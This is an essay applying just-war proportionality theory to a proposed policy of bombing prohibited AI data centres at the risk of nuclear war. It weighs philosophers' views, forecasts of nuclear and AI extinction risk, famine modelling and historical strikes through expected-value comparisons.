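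In 1968, a nuclear war would have been far worse than the occupation that a NATO intervention would have aimed to end. For supporters of the strike policy the comparison is reversed, because they believe extinction would be far worse than the nuclear war they are prepared to risk, and they are surely right about that. The Cold War cases are more useful to the policy's opponents, because the harm in those cases was certain. Soviet tanks were already in Prague, so NATO would have risked nuclear war to reverse a wrong that everyone could see, whereas the coalition would risk it to prevent a disaster that might not have happened anyway.

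### When the enemy chooses to retaliate

If the country hosting the data centre launches a nuclear weapon, the coalition might blame the deaths on that country's leaders, who chose to launch it. Hurka argues that if an enemy's wrongful choice always removed our responsibility for what followed, no war with a just cause could be disproportionate, because all its harm would result from the enemy's wrongful decision to resist. NATO could then have defended Czechoslovakia knowing that nuclear war would follow, and no one could have objected, which Hurka finds very hard to accept. He thinks it may be correct to count every resulting death in full, whoever else helped cause it, but he has doubts about cases involving suicide bombers and civilians who volunteer as human shields.

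He also considers a partial discount, for cases where the victim made the choice or where someone else's choice only increased the harm our act was already causing. In the Gulf War of 1991, allied bombing damaged Iraq's water filtration plants, and more civilians died because their government was slow to repair them. The delay made the bombing's effects worse but did not start a new attack. A nuclear launch is a new attack, so this discount would not have applied to NATO's case in 1968 and would not apply to the coalition's. Hurka finds no decisive argument for any of these views and leaves the question open.

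McMahan comes closer to an answer, with an example much like the strike. Justitia is fighting a just war against Aggressia, which sincerely threatens to destroy the capital of Justitia's closest ally with a nuclear weapon if Justitia fights on. Justitia's leaders know that the city will survive if they stop, and McMahan cannot believe that this is irrelevant to whether they may continue. He also rejects treating Aggressia's decision as a natural force, like an avalanche that Justitia's guns might set off. He tentatively concludes that the deaths in the city count, but at a "somewhat discounted" weight.

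He does not say how large the discount should be. If it were as much as half, a war that would kill a hundred million people would weigh as heavily as one in which the coalition itself killed fifty million. Estimates of how likely the host is to retaliate could easily differ by more than a factor of two, so a discount of this size would seldom settle whether the war was proportionate.

The argument for a discount is also strongest when the enemy's choice is plainly wrong. Destroying a city in retaliation for the bombing of a building would be wrong whatever the host believed about AI. A nuclear strike on the remote airfield the bombers came from is a harder case if the host had good reason to think the bombing was unprovoked.

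Some defenders of preventive war argue that a state wrongs its rival by declaring an intention to attack and preparing to do so, and that the rival may then strike first. In his conversation with Gildea, Rodin replies that a published doctrine of preventive war is itself a declared intention to attack, backed by preparations. The strike policy would fit that description, since Yudkowsky wants states to announce it well in advance. By the same argument, a host that planned to build a prohibited data centre could claim a right to attack the coalition. A supporter could avoid this problem by basing the case for the strike on the danger of the training run, not on any hostile plan.

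If the coalition retaliated with nuclear weapons, the deaths it caused would count in full. It could promise never to do so, but the host would then have less reason to hold back.

### Neutral countries that share the benefit

A farmer in Brazil who has no part in the conflict might die in the nuclear war or be saved from the AI system. Hurka expressly leaves neutral civilians out of his comparison of lives, but McMahan offers a principle that could cover them, which is that a benefit can offset a harm when both go to the same person. His example is a just war that destroys an arms dealer's warehouse in a third country but increases the dealer's sales. McMahan thinks this seldom happens in war, where the benefits usually go to one group and the harms to another. A strike against an AI system that threatened everyone would be an exception, because the people it might harm would also benefit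 from it.

Invented figures can illustrate the principle. Suppose the policy raises the risk of nuclear war by two percentage points, and such a war would kill a quarter of the people in the farmer's region. His chance of dying in a nuclear war rises by half a point. If the policy also lowers the risk of AI extinction by one point, he is safer on balance. A woman who lives just across the border from the data centre, where the same war would kill three quarters of the population, gets the same one-point benefit, but her chance of dying in the war rises by one and a half points. The policy makes her less safe, so the coalition cannot justify what it does to her by pointing to a gain of her own. It would have to justify the danger to her as a lesser evil, which requires a much larger benefit to other people.

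Even the farmer might object, because he gets only a chance of a benefit in return for a chance of harm, whereas the arms dealer actually receives his money. If the war came and the AI system would have been harmless, the farmer would die having gained nothing. He also never agreed to the exchange and may think the danger from AI is imaginary. Consent cannot be a strict requirement, because people impose risks on strangers all the time. Seth Lazar notes in *Duty and Doubt* that drivers impose a small risk of serious harm on everyone they pass, often for something as trivial as buying chocolate. But a driver endangers a few people at a time under rules that a community has had a chance to debate, whereas the coalition would be deciding for billions of people who had no vote.

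A country under attack may have more freedom to disregard harm to its neighbours. Hurka thinks we would not condemn a nation for resisting an invader, even if it knew that its success would start an arms race and eventually a war between two other countries. The coalition could argue that it too is defending itself. But the arms race in Hurka's example leads to war slowly, through the decisions of several governments, whereas nuclear retaliation would be a direct response to the coalition's strike.

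Some of this harm may be permissible but still wrong the people who suffer it. Lazar counts this possibility among the basic commitments of his kind of ethics, and says the people wronged may be owed an apology or reparation. Bostrom's suggestion to compensate the people of the target country fits this view, and neutral countries would have at least as good a claim to compensation.

### Future generations

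Hurka places no time limit on the benefits that count. If defending a country will keep its citizens free a century from now, that helps make the defence proportionate, and a war that really ended all war would have an enormous benefit. At first sight, this allows the coalition to count everyone who would live in the future because it prevented extinction.

The people in Hurka's examples, however, will live whether or not their country wins, and the war affects only how free or safe they are. Extinction would prevent future people from existing at all. On most ordinary views of harm and rights, a person who never exists suffers no harm and has no rights to violate. This is a serious problem for McMahan's test of wide proportionality, which weighs harm to innocent people against greater harm to other innocent people. McMahan also suspects that preventing harm does more to justify killing than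 providing a pure benefit, and a chance to exist looks more like a pure benefit, if it is a benefit at all.

One could still argue that the continuation of humanity matters for its own sake, or that people now alive have a strong interest in it. The coalition could say that the existence of future generations would follow directly from achieving its just cause, the survival of the present one. In a later chapter, *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008), Hurka counts economic benefits when they follow directly from achieving the just cause. McMahan points out that Hurka makes an exception for the pleasure citizens take in a victory, so a causal link to the just cause cannot be enough for a benefit to count. The survival of humanity obviously matters more than that pleasure, but Hurka's rule does not explain why.

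Whether future people count greatly affects the comparison, because they could vastly outnumber the living. Even if the coalition leaves them out, extinction still means the death of about eight billion people. If it includes them, it must count them on both sides of the comparison, since a nuclear war would also prevent many births and might, at worst, end humanity.

### Facts, evidence and beliefs

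The coalition has to decide before anyone knows whether the AI system would have killed people. Lazar describes a similar problem for firefighters, who sometimes burn undergrowth to prevent a larger fire. If the wind is going to change and blow the flames into a town, lighting the fire is objectively wrong, meaning wrong given all the facts. If the firefighters had no reason to expect the change, lighting it may still be subjectively permissible, meaning permissible given their imperfect information. Lazar does not settle whether their information should mean the evidence they had or what they believed.

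A standard based on the facts would give the coalition no guidance. It might not allow a clear verdict afterwards either, because a successful strike would destroy the system that could have shown whether the danger was real. A standard based on belief would be too lenient, because a government taken in by a hoax could start a nuclear war and claim that its decision was proportionate. A standard based on the evidence is the best of the three, because it can guide a decision and still allow others to criticise a government for being careless or credulous.

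It is less clear how a government should use this evidence. Tomlin (2019), in *Subjective proportionality*, argues that it is a mistake to simply multiply each harm and benefit by its probability and compare the results, and begins to develop a more sophisticated method. The simple calculation also conflicts with McMahan's view that killing people is worse than failing to save them. A government could correct for this by giving extra weight to deaths it causes, and Lazar thinks standard decision theory is flexible enough to allow this. But he rejects the most familiar argument for maximising expected value, which is that it produces the best results on average in the long run. For someone who believes in rights, good average results do not excuse violating them. The argument is also weak here because a state cannot gamble on extinction many times and wait for the results to even out.

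If the strike reduced everyone's risk of death by one in a million, it would save about eight thousand lives in expectation and kill twenty people in the data centre, but no single person's prospects would improve by much. Lazar thinks we should be sceptical of attempts to justify serious harm to a few people by adding up small benefits to many. A supporter of the strike could reply that each person gets a small chance of a large benefit, being saved from death.

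### How much an attacker must know

Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, argues that the case for or against a preventive war depends mainly on what the attacker can know. He thinks a nation could permissibly attack at once if it knew, with the certainty of a mathematical proof, that another nation would attack it in two years and that more people would die if it waited. Real governments are never that certain, and they usually learn more by waiting. He thinks the rule that a threat must be imminent is justified only as a sensible allowance for human error.

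Dipert assumes that proportionality is satisfied so that he can focus on knowledge, but his conditions also help show when a government may rely on a predicted harm. He suggests, as a rough formula, that the justification for war is proportional to P × H × W, where P is the probability of an enemy attack, H is the harm it would do and W is the danger of waiting. Each factor must also reach its own minimum, so an enormous harm cannot make up for a low probability. The evidence must make the threat "all but certain", and leaders must not only feel sure but also have grounds for thinking that their sources and methods have usually been right. A graver threat lowers the standard of evidence somewhat, but "somewhat likely" is never enough.

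Dipert bases his figure of about 90 per cent accuracy partly on computer simulations of a repeated game in which two players can cooperate or attack. Total destruction increased when much more than a tenth of the preventive attacks were mistaken. Dipert warns that this result depends heavily on the payoffs he chose. It is also a poor guide to extinction, because his players survive every round.

His view can be tested on two allied states, A and B, that share all their evidence about a foreign training run, including satellite photographs, chip counts and research on AI safety. A puts the chance that the run will end in extinction at 95 per cent, and B puts it at 2 per cent. If proportionality depended on belief, A could be right to bomb the data centre and B wrong to help with the same operation. If it depends on the evidence, at least one of them has misread it, unless it is too thin to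 rule out either figure.

Dipert would probably tell A not to strike. He holds that a state's failure to persuade like-minded nations, especially those with their own intelligence services, is strong evidence that its case falls short. A could reply that B's judgement is distorted because B has invested heavily in AI or lies within range of the host's missiles. That might be true, but A would need to show it. A would also struggle to show that its methods had been reliable, since nobody has a record of correctly predicting extinctions caused by machines. Requiring a track record seems too strict, because it would rule out force against any new kind of danger, however good the evidence was.

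Better intelligence would not necessarily resolve the disagreement between A and B, because they disagree about what a trained system would do, which photographs cannot show. Dipert expects satellites and sensors to make some preventive wars easier to justify, and they could well confirm that a data centre exists and how large it is, but A and B already agree on those facts.

Agreement between allies is not a reliable safeguard either. Dipert thought that British, Italian, Spanish and Polish support for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was probably enough to pass his test of persuasion, yet Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction. If B adopted A's estimate after reading the same reports, their agreement would add little evidence.

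A's 95 per cent would meet Dipert's threshold if the evidence supported it, but the 10 per cent that Scher and colleagues rely on is far below that threshold. They could answer that Dipert was thinking of threats to a single nation, and that the standard should be much lower when everyone's life is at stake. Dipert does allow that a threat of total destruction calls for "slightly less" certainty than the threat of losing one city. But he also asks a government to imagine every other nation launching a preventive war in the same circumstances. If a 10 per cent chance of extinction were enough, any nuclear power could attack a rival's biological laboratory whenever its own experts put the risk that high.

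## What is known about the probabilities and the death tolls

Figures for the risks of nuclear war and extinction by AI come mostly from asking people what they think. Governments have tested nuclear weapons some two thousand times, and the United States used two on Japanese cities in 1945. Although AI has no comparable history, no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war either, so nobody can work out the probability of one by counting past cases.

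### Forecasts of nuclear war

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the largest survey of nuclear experts. In it, 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of short-term forecasting) estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among the experts and 1 per cent among the superforecasters. A sample of the American public gave 10 per cent.

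The experts' figure works out to about one chance in 400 each year, and the superforecasters' to about one in 2,000, if the risk is spread evenly over the roughly twenty years the question covered. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the gap, since the median participant spent nine hours on the two rounds of questions and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. The more worried participants cited wars involving nuclear powers and the decay of arms control, while the less worried ones cited how long deterrence had lasted.

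Older surveys are difficult to compare because each asked about a different event. In 1997, eleven nuclear experts estimated a 29 per cent chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047. In 2005, 79 specialists in national security and non-proliferation estimated a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, but this counts only slightly against their estimate, since they had put the chance of no attack at 80 per cent.

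Most of the people Williams and colleagues surveyed lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia or Eastern Europe. This weakens the survey as evidence about the strike policy, whose consequences depend on how leaders in Beijing or Moscow would react to an attack. All these forecasts also estimate the background risk, which exists whether or not anyone threatens to bomb a data centre.

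### How many people a nuclear war would kill

A threshold of 10 million deaths does not specify the size of the war. The most widely discussed estimates of the toll come from an international group of climate, crop and fisheries scientists, who in 2022 modelled six possible nuclear wars. In their model, nuclear explosions set cities on fire and the fires lift soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. The soot blocks sunlight for years, harvests fail, and countries stop exporting food. Four of the six scenarios show the range of estimated deaths.

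| War | Weapons used on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, medium | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India and Pakistan, largest | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and its allies against Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

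In every row, hunger accounts for at least nine in ten deaths. Many of those deaths would occur in countries that no weapon hit, so neutral civilians would suffer a much larger share of the harm than they do in ordinary wars.

The famine figures depend heavily on what the survivors do. The modellers assumed that international trade in food would stop and that people would eat half the grain now fed to livestock. If countries instead shared food equally, and people ate all of that grain and wasted no food at home, there would be enough for everyone in the same model, even after the largest simulated war between India and Pakistan. Such cooperation cannot be counted on after a nuclear war, but the survivors' behaviour could change the death toll in that scenario by more than two billion.

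Technology might also reduce the toll. According to *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025), the United States could feasibly feed its population on industrially produced food, such as protein from microbes, if it had some warning. This would do little for poor countries that lack the factories.

Researchers still use these famine figures. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites a range of 0.26 to 5.3 billion people without enough food. It also estimates that damage to the ozone layer would cause more than 75,000 additional deaths in some cases, a tiny number compared with those left without enough food.

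Critics of the modelling mostly dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a long dispute between scientists at universities and civilian agencies, who generally expect severe cooling, and scientists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, who don't. Studies on both sides largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet. Ross suspects the weapons laboratories have an interest in the answer, because a war that starved the attacker would make a first strike pointless. He may be right, but their motive doesn't settle how high smoke rises from a burning city, and he accepts that the university scientists had political concerns of their own.

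Congress asked the US National Academies to review the evidence. For *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the National Academies committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate a death toll for any scenario. It concluded that each step from explosion to famine adds uncertainty, and that the uncertainty is greatest for the fires and their emissions and for how ecosystems, economies and people would respond. The committee's brief excluded radioactive fallout, so the report omits one cause of death.

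The committee's largest scenario uses 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the 4,400 in the famine model's worst case. The committee considers a state more likely to use around half its arsenal than all of it. It also wants future studies to include targets outside cities, where there is less to burn. For a war between the United States and Russia, 5 billion deaths therefore looks more like a high-end figure than a typical one. But the famine model already reaches 2.5 billion deaths with 500 weapons. A United Nations panel will report on the same subject in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

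### Whether a nuclear war could end humanity

Even the worst case in the famine model leaves around a billion people alive. Australia does unusually well because it grows a lot of wheat and its harvest would shrink little or even increase. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. The count of people without food stops at the end of the second year, although the cooling would last about a decade. A society that had lost most of its people might also go on declining for other reasons. Even so, extinction would require much more than the famine.

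Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, reached a similar view in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) when he considered whether an AI system could wipe out humanity by setting off the world's nuclear weapons. He thought people were too numerous and too widely scattered for it to succeed. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at about 1 in 1,000. His category includes a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, so his figure for extinction alone would be lower.

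In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about nuclear war and AI in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, who wrote up part of the project with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and argument. The tournament treated humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived. These were the median answers for the period up to 2100, with each field's experts answering for that field.

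| Event by 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity | 8% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Dividing the median probability of extinction by the median probability of catastrophe gives only a rough idea of how often each group expected a catastrophe to end in extinction. For nuclear war, the result is about one in fifteen for the experts and one in fifty for the superforecasters. For AI, it is about one in four for the experts and one in five or six for the superforecasters. On these numbers, the two dangers differ less in how likely they are to kill many people than in how likely they are to cause extinction.

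Williams and colleagues list only twelve nuclear experts behind the 8 per cent figure, so inviting a couple of different people might have changed it a good deal.

### Forecasts of extinction by AI

AI experts in the tournament thought extinction by AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The disagreement persisted through months of discussion in which participants had incentives to persuade one another. Yet the table also shows that both groups thought extinction by AI roughly five times as likely as extinction by nuclear war, so they disagreed much more about the size of the two risks than about which was greater.

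These forecasts are now mostly of historical interest. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI has since progressed faster than either group expected. According to the Longterm Wiki page *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the outcomes in AI progress that occurred, and experts 24.6 per cent. This makes the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent estimate moderately less trustworthy, but no more than that, because someone who underestimates how fast AI will learn mathematics can still be right that it won't kill everyone.

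Surveys of AI researchers involve far more people, each of whom puts in much less effort. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading conferences and journals. The median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance.

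When Grace and colleagues asked a separate group about the same outcome specifically through humans losing control of AI, the median was 10 per cent rather than 5. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so its probability cannot exceed the probability of extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered the two questions, and mentioning loss of control may have brought a vivid example to mind. Still, a researcher who says 5 per cent probably does not hold a settled view that would stay the same if someone rephrased the question.

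In September 2026, much higher estimates reached the general public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, supported him and put the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. Gunitsky's *We're all going to die?* (2026) lists the figures that followed: 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, 20 per cent from Elon Musk, and 10 to 25 per cent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

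These people were not all answering the same question. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes to Amodei a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. Hinton's figure is for extinction, but Axios gives no period for it. If the danger were spread evenly over time, Hubinger's 10 per cent in a decade would mean more than twenty times the yearly risk of the tournament's 3 per cent before 2100.

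The September figures are also hard to interpret. Nobody surveyed a sample of researchers, and reporters are more likely to quote one who says 20 per cent than one who says 0.2 per cent. Axios adds that people inside a laboratory can say 10 per cent to mean that they are enormously uncertain about an unprecedented technology. Gunitsky, a political scientist, thinks it is acceptable to use such numbers as long as everyone treats them as subjective confidence levels and not as lottery odds.

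Yudkowsky's own estimate is above 95 per cent, but he and Soares do not claim to be certain. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page that accompanies their book, they compare the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to shouting to a friend that the poison they are about to drink will kill them. They consider the shout reasonable even if a brilliant doctor might save the friend.

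A forecaster can reach a lower probability of extinction by dividing the path to it into stages and multiplying their probabilities. Suppose extinction requires five things to happen, including that someone builds superintelligence, that training fails to make it safe, and that no early disaster frightens governments into acting. If each has a 90 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of extinction is 59 per cent, but if each has an 80 per cent chance, it falls to 33 per cent. Small changes at each stage make a large difference to the result. Yudkowsky has long objected that people who reason this way tend to list too many stages and to forget that one failure makes the next more likely. His warning is fair, but a forecaster who refuses to list any stages gives other people very little to check.

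Estimates of the risk vary more for AI than for nuclear war. Most informed estimates of the chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 fall between 1 and 10 per cent, whereas estimates of the chance of extinction by AI run from well under 1 per cent to nearly certain. Scientists also understand how a warhead kills people, while how an AI system would do so is largely conjecture. More is therefore known about the nuclear danger, but most of that extra knowledge concerns what happens after a war begins, and the strike policy depends on the chance of starting one.

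### The chance that a strike leads to nuclear use

None of the surveys above included a question on how likely a nuclear-armed state would be to use nuclear weapons after a conventional attack on one of its data centres. Williams and colleagues asked the closest question. Their median participant expected the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 to triple if Russia and NATO fought each other, and the median expert expected it roughly to double if China invaded Taiwan.

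Applied to a strike on a Russian data centre, the tripling would raise an expert's estimate from 5 per cent to 15 and a superforecaster's from 1 per cent to 3, increases of ten and two percentage points. These increases apply only if the strike happens. If the announced threat had a nine in ten chance of deterring the project, the added nuclear risk would fall to one point for the expert and a fifth of a point for the superforecaster, ignoring any danger that the threat itself creates.

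The borrowed estimate could be too high or too low for a raid on one building. Violent conflict between Russia and NATO could mean months of fighting over a Baltic state, which is much worse than a single raid. But a raid deep inside Russia might look to its government like the first wave of a larger attack. The survey also counted only wars that killed at least 10 million people, so its figures would leave out a single warhead fired at an empty airfield.

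A government might instead look to past strikes. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a reactor that Syria was building in 2007. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not strike back at the time. Syria did not retaliate either, and Israel helped by not publicly acknowledging the 2007 strike for more than ten years, which let the Syrian government pretend little had happened. The strike policy would give up that advantage because it relies on the coalition announcing in advance what it will bomb and why.

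Iran responded more forcefully. After American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, it gave warning and then fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed within days. When the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, Iran retaliated much more widely. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a mainly legal analysis from Just Security, recounts how Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states, including the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. On 1 March its drones set fire to two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and a drone that came down nearby damaged a third in Bahrain.

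People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and the data centres there were still not working normally on 11 March. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March in response to the attacks on Amazon's. Cheap drones were enough to attack data centres, and retaliation in kind came within days. But none of these attacks was an attempt to stop the training of a dangerous AI system, and all took place in a war that had already begun.

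More importantly, Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the lack of a nuclear response from them is almost no evidence of what Russia or China would do. Their weakness probably also encouraged the attackers. Israel bombed Osirak partly so that it would never have to consider bombing a nuclear-armed Iraq.

Attacks on states that do have nuclear weapons are better evidence. In May 2025, India and Pakistan struck each other's air bases, one of them close to the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's arsenal, and then agreed to a ceasefire. A few weeks later, Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Iran has repeatedly fired missiles at Israel, which almost certainly has a nuclear arsenal. None of these attacks led to nuclear use, which shows that a nuclear-armed government can lose important military equipment without using its warheads.

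These five attacks cannot show that the risk is small. If each had a 10 per cent chance of provoking a nuclear response, there would still be a 59 per cent chance that none of the five did. Someone who put the chance at 10 per cent and someone who put it at 1 per cent could both see the five cases as confirming their estimate. The attacks also differed in aim from the strike policy, because neither India nor Ukraine was trying to permanently deny its enemy a technology that the enemy might consider essential to its future power.

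### The Chinese ship in the Middle East

A more recent incident seems to show how easily two nuclear powers could go to war by mistake. CNN reported in September 2026 that a false intelligence report, written with the help of an AI chatbot, had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces began planning a response (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

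According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which summarises the CNN story, the military prepared to intercept the ship but called off the operation when officials found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the intelligence report "almost started a war". The US military command for the Middle East did not immediately comment, and CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying.

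Biddle (2026), in The Intercept article *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, presents the incident as one that could have led to human extinction, but the evidence does not support that. Nobody boarded the ship or fired a shot. Extinction would have required China to respond to a boarding with force, the fighting to become nuclear, and the nuclear war to kill far more people than even the worst famine scenario predicts. If CNN's sources are right, a false report prompted military preparations before anyone caught it.

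The incident is still relevant because a coalition following the strike policy would have to decide from intelligence reports whether a building abroad held a prohibited cluster. Its analysts would very likely use AI to help them. A mistaken strike would carry the full nuclear risk without reducing the danger from AI. The incident can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen, because nobody outside the military knows how many reports of this kind are correct or how many false ones go unnoticed.

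### How much a strike would lower the danger from AI

Similarly, respondents to the AI surveys estimated how likely extinction is, but were not asked how much destroying a particular data centre, or threatening to, would reduce that likelihood. Someone who puts the total risk at 10 per cent might think the strike policy would remove nearly all of it, by making governments everywhere take the ban seriously, or hardly any, because another project would build equally dangerous AI a year later.

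Williams and colleagues asked their participants how six policies would change the risk of nuclear catastrophe. The median expert thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25 per cent, and that all six policies together would halve it. The median superforecaster put the combined reduction at 42 per cent. A survey could ask experts on AI and on nuclear weapons about the strike policy in the same way and obtain both of the missing numbers, though the answers would no doubt vary widely.

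The same raids provide little evidence about nuclear retaliation, but rather more about whether force stops a determined government. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) argues that the Israeli attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme with much more support than the earlier one had. By contrast, there is no sign that the Syrian government ever rebuilt its reactor. After the strikes on Iran in June 2025, American estimates of the delay to its nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. The United States and Israel were bombing the country again eight months later, though not only because of that programme.

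AI projects differ from reactors in ways that could help or hurt the attackers. Very few factories make advanced chips, so a coalition that controlled the supply could make a destroyed cluster hard to replace. But a company can copy a trained model to another country in hours, and better algorithms keep reducing the hardware a new attempt needs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a project delayed two years by a strike would need only about a ninth of the original computing power, and the smaller cluster would be easier to hide.

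## The expected-value comparison, step by step

The most direct way to combine these death tolls and probabilities is to compare expected values. An expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a government counts only deaths, the strike policy passes when:

risk reduction × deaths in an AI extinction > added nuclear risk × deaths in a nuclear war

The left side gives the deaths the policy prevents on average, and the right side gives the deaths it adds. The background danger of nuclear war appears on neither side, because the policy does not cause it.

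### Two worked cases

Extinction caused by AI would kill about 8 billion people. A war between the United States and Russia might kill 5 billion, which is near the top of the published range. Suppose the policy lowers the risk of extinction by half a percentage point and raises the risk of such a war by two points. It averts 0.005 × 8 billion = 40 million expected deaths and adds 0.02 × 5 billion = 100 million, so it fails the comparison.

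Suppose instead that a coalition faces a much greater danger and has a much more effective policy, which lowers the AI risk by 25 percentage points but raises the nuclear risk by 20. The policy averts 2 billion expected deaths and adds 1 billion, so it passes, even though it adds a one-in-five chance of the worst war in history. Readers may be right to find that result alarming, but the arithmetic is correct, so they would have to object to the method or the inputs.

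With these death tolls, the policy breaks even when the risk reduction is five-eighths of the added nuclear risk. A less deadly war lowers that fraction. If the war killed 2.5 billion people, the weaker policy would add 50 million expected deaths and still fail. Without a famine, the war would cause only the 360 million direct deaths, and the policy would add about 7 million expected deaths and pass easily. Whether the weaker policy passes can therefore depend on how much soot burning cities send into the upper atmosphere.

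The comparison also counts a death the coalition causes the same as a death it fails to prevent. McMahan discounts deaths that an enemy chooses to inflict, but even a discount of one half would not make the weaker policy proportionate, since the discounted 50 million deaths would still exceed the 40 million prevented. His view about killing bystanders is a bigger problem for the stronger policy. In his illustration, one may kill at most five people as a side effect of saving a hundred, whereas the stronger policy kills one for every two it saves. But most of its possible victims, like the farmer in Brazil, also stand to benefit from it. For an average person, the policy removes a 25-point risk of death and adds a 12.5-point risk.

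### Why the total risk of extinction is the wrong figure

The total risk of extinction does not appear in the condition, although it sounds natural to base the comparison on it. One reader of the TIME article did so on the Effective Altruism Forum, writing that a massive increase in the risk of nuclear war would be worth it for someone who, like Yudkowsky, put the chance of extinction above 99 per cent. For anyone below 20 per cent, the reader thought, "this plan is absolutely insane".

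If the added nuclear risk stays at two percentage points, the policy has to cut the AI extinction risk by more than 1.25 points to pass the simple comparison. Someone who puts the total AI risk at 99 per cent may think a strike would cut it by only half a point, because they expect another project to build the same system two years later, so the policy fails. Someone who puts the total at 10 per cent may think the threat of a strike would halve it by keeping every government inside the treaty. This five-point reduction averts 400 million expected deaths, compared with the 100 million added by the nuclear risk, so the policy passes.

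The total AI extinction risk limits how much nuclear risk a policy can justify adding, because no policy can remove more risk than there is. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is right, eliminating all of that risk could justify adding at most about 0.6 percentage points of nuclear risk. If the AI risk is 10 per cent, the limit is 16 points.

The reader's claim about 99 per cent is also stronger than the simple comparison suggests, because the two catastrophes could kill many of the same people. If AI is going to kill everyone anyway, most victims of a nuclear war lose only the years between the war and the extinction. The table includes a correction for this overlap under the weaker policy, on the assumptions that the background risk of nuclear war is 5 per cent, that the two dangers are independent, and that an AI extinction would kill everyone who had survived the war.

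| Total AI risk before the policy | Expected AI deaths averted | Expected nuclear deaths added, among people AI would not have killed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 million | 92 million | Fails |
| 50% | 40 million | 52 million | Fails |
| 99% | 40 million | 3 million | Passes |

A person who is nearly certain of extinction therefore has reason to accept almost any policy that substantially reduces the risk. If the probability of extinction is 50 per cent, the correction is too small to change the result, and at 10 per cent it hardly matters.

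If deaths are all that matter, a strike that only achieves delay fails the proportionality test at every level of total risk, even 99 per cent. The strike does better if we count years of life instead. If extinction is nearly certain and ten years away, a two-year delay gives 8 billion people about 16 billion more years in total. The two percentage points of nuclear risk take away about 1 billion years, since 100 million expected victims lose ten years each. Whether proportionality should count deaths or years is a moral question that ordinary wars seldom raise, because their survivors can usually expect to live for decades.

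The assumption that the two dangers are independent is also doubtful. A large nuclear war would destroy data centres and chip factories and probably delay AI by many years. Strictly speaking, the calculation should count that delay as a benefit of the policy.

### Where the added nuclear risk comes from

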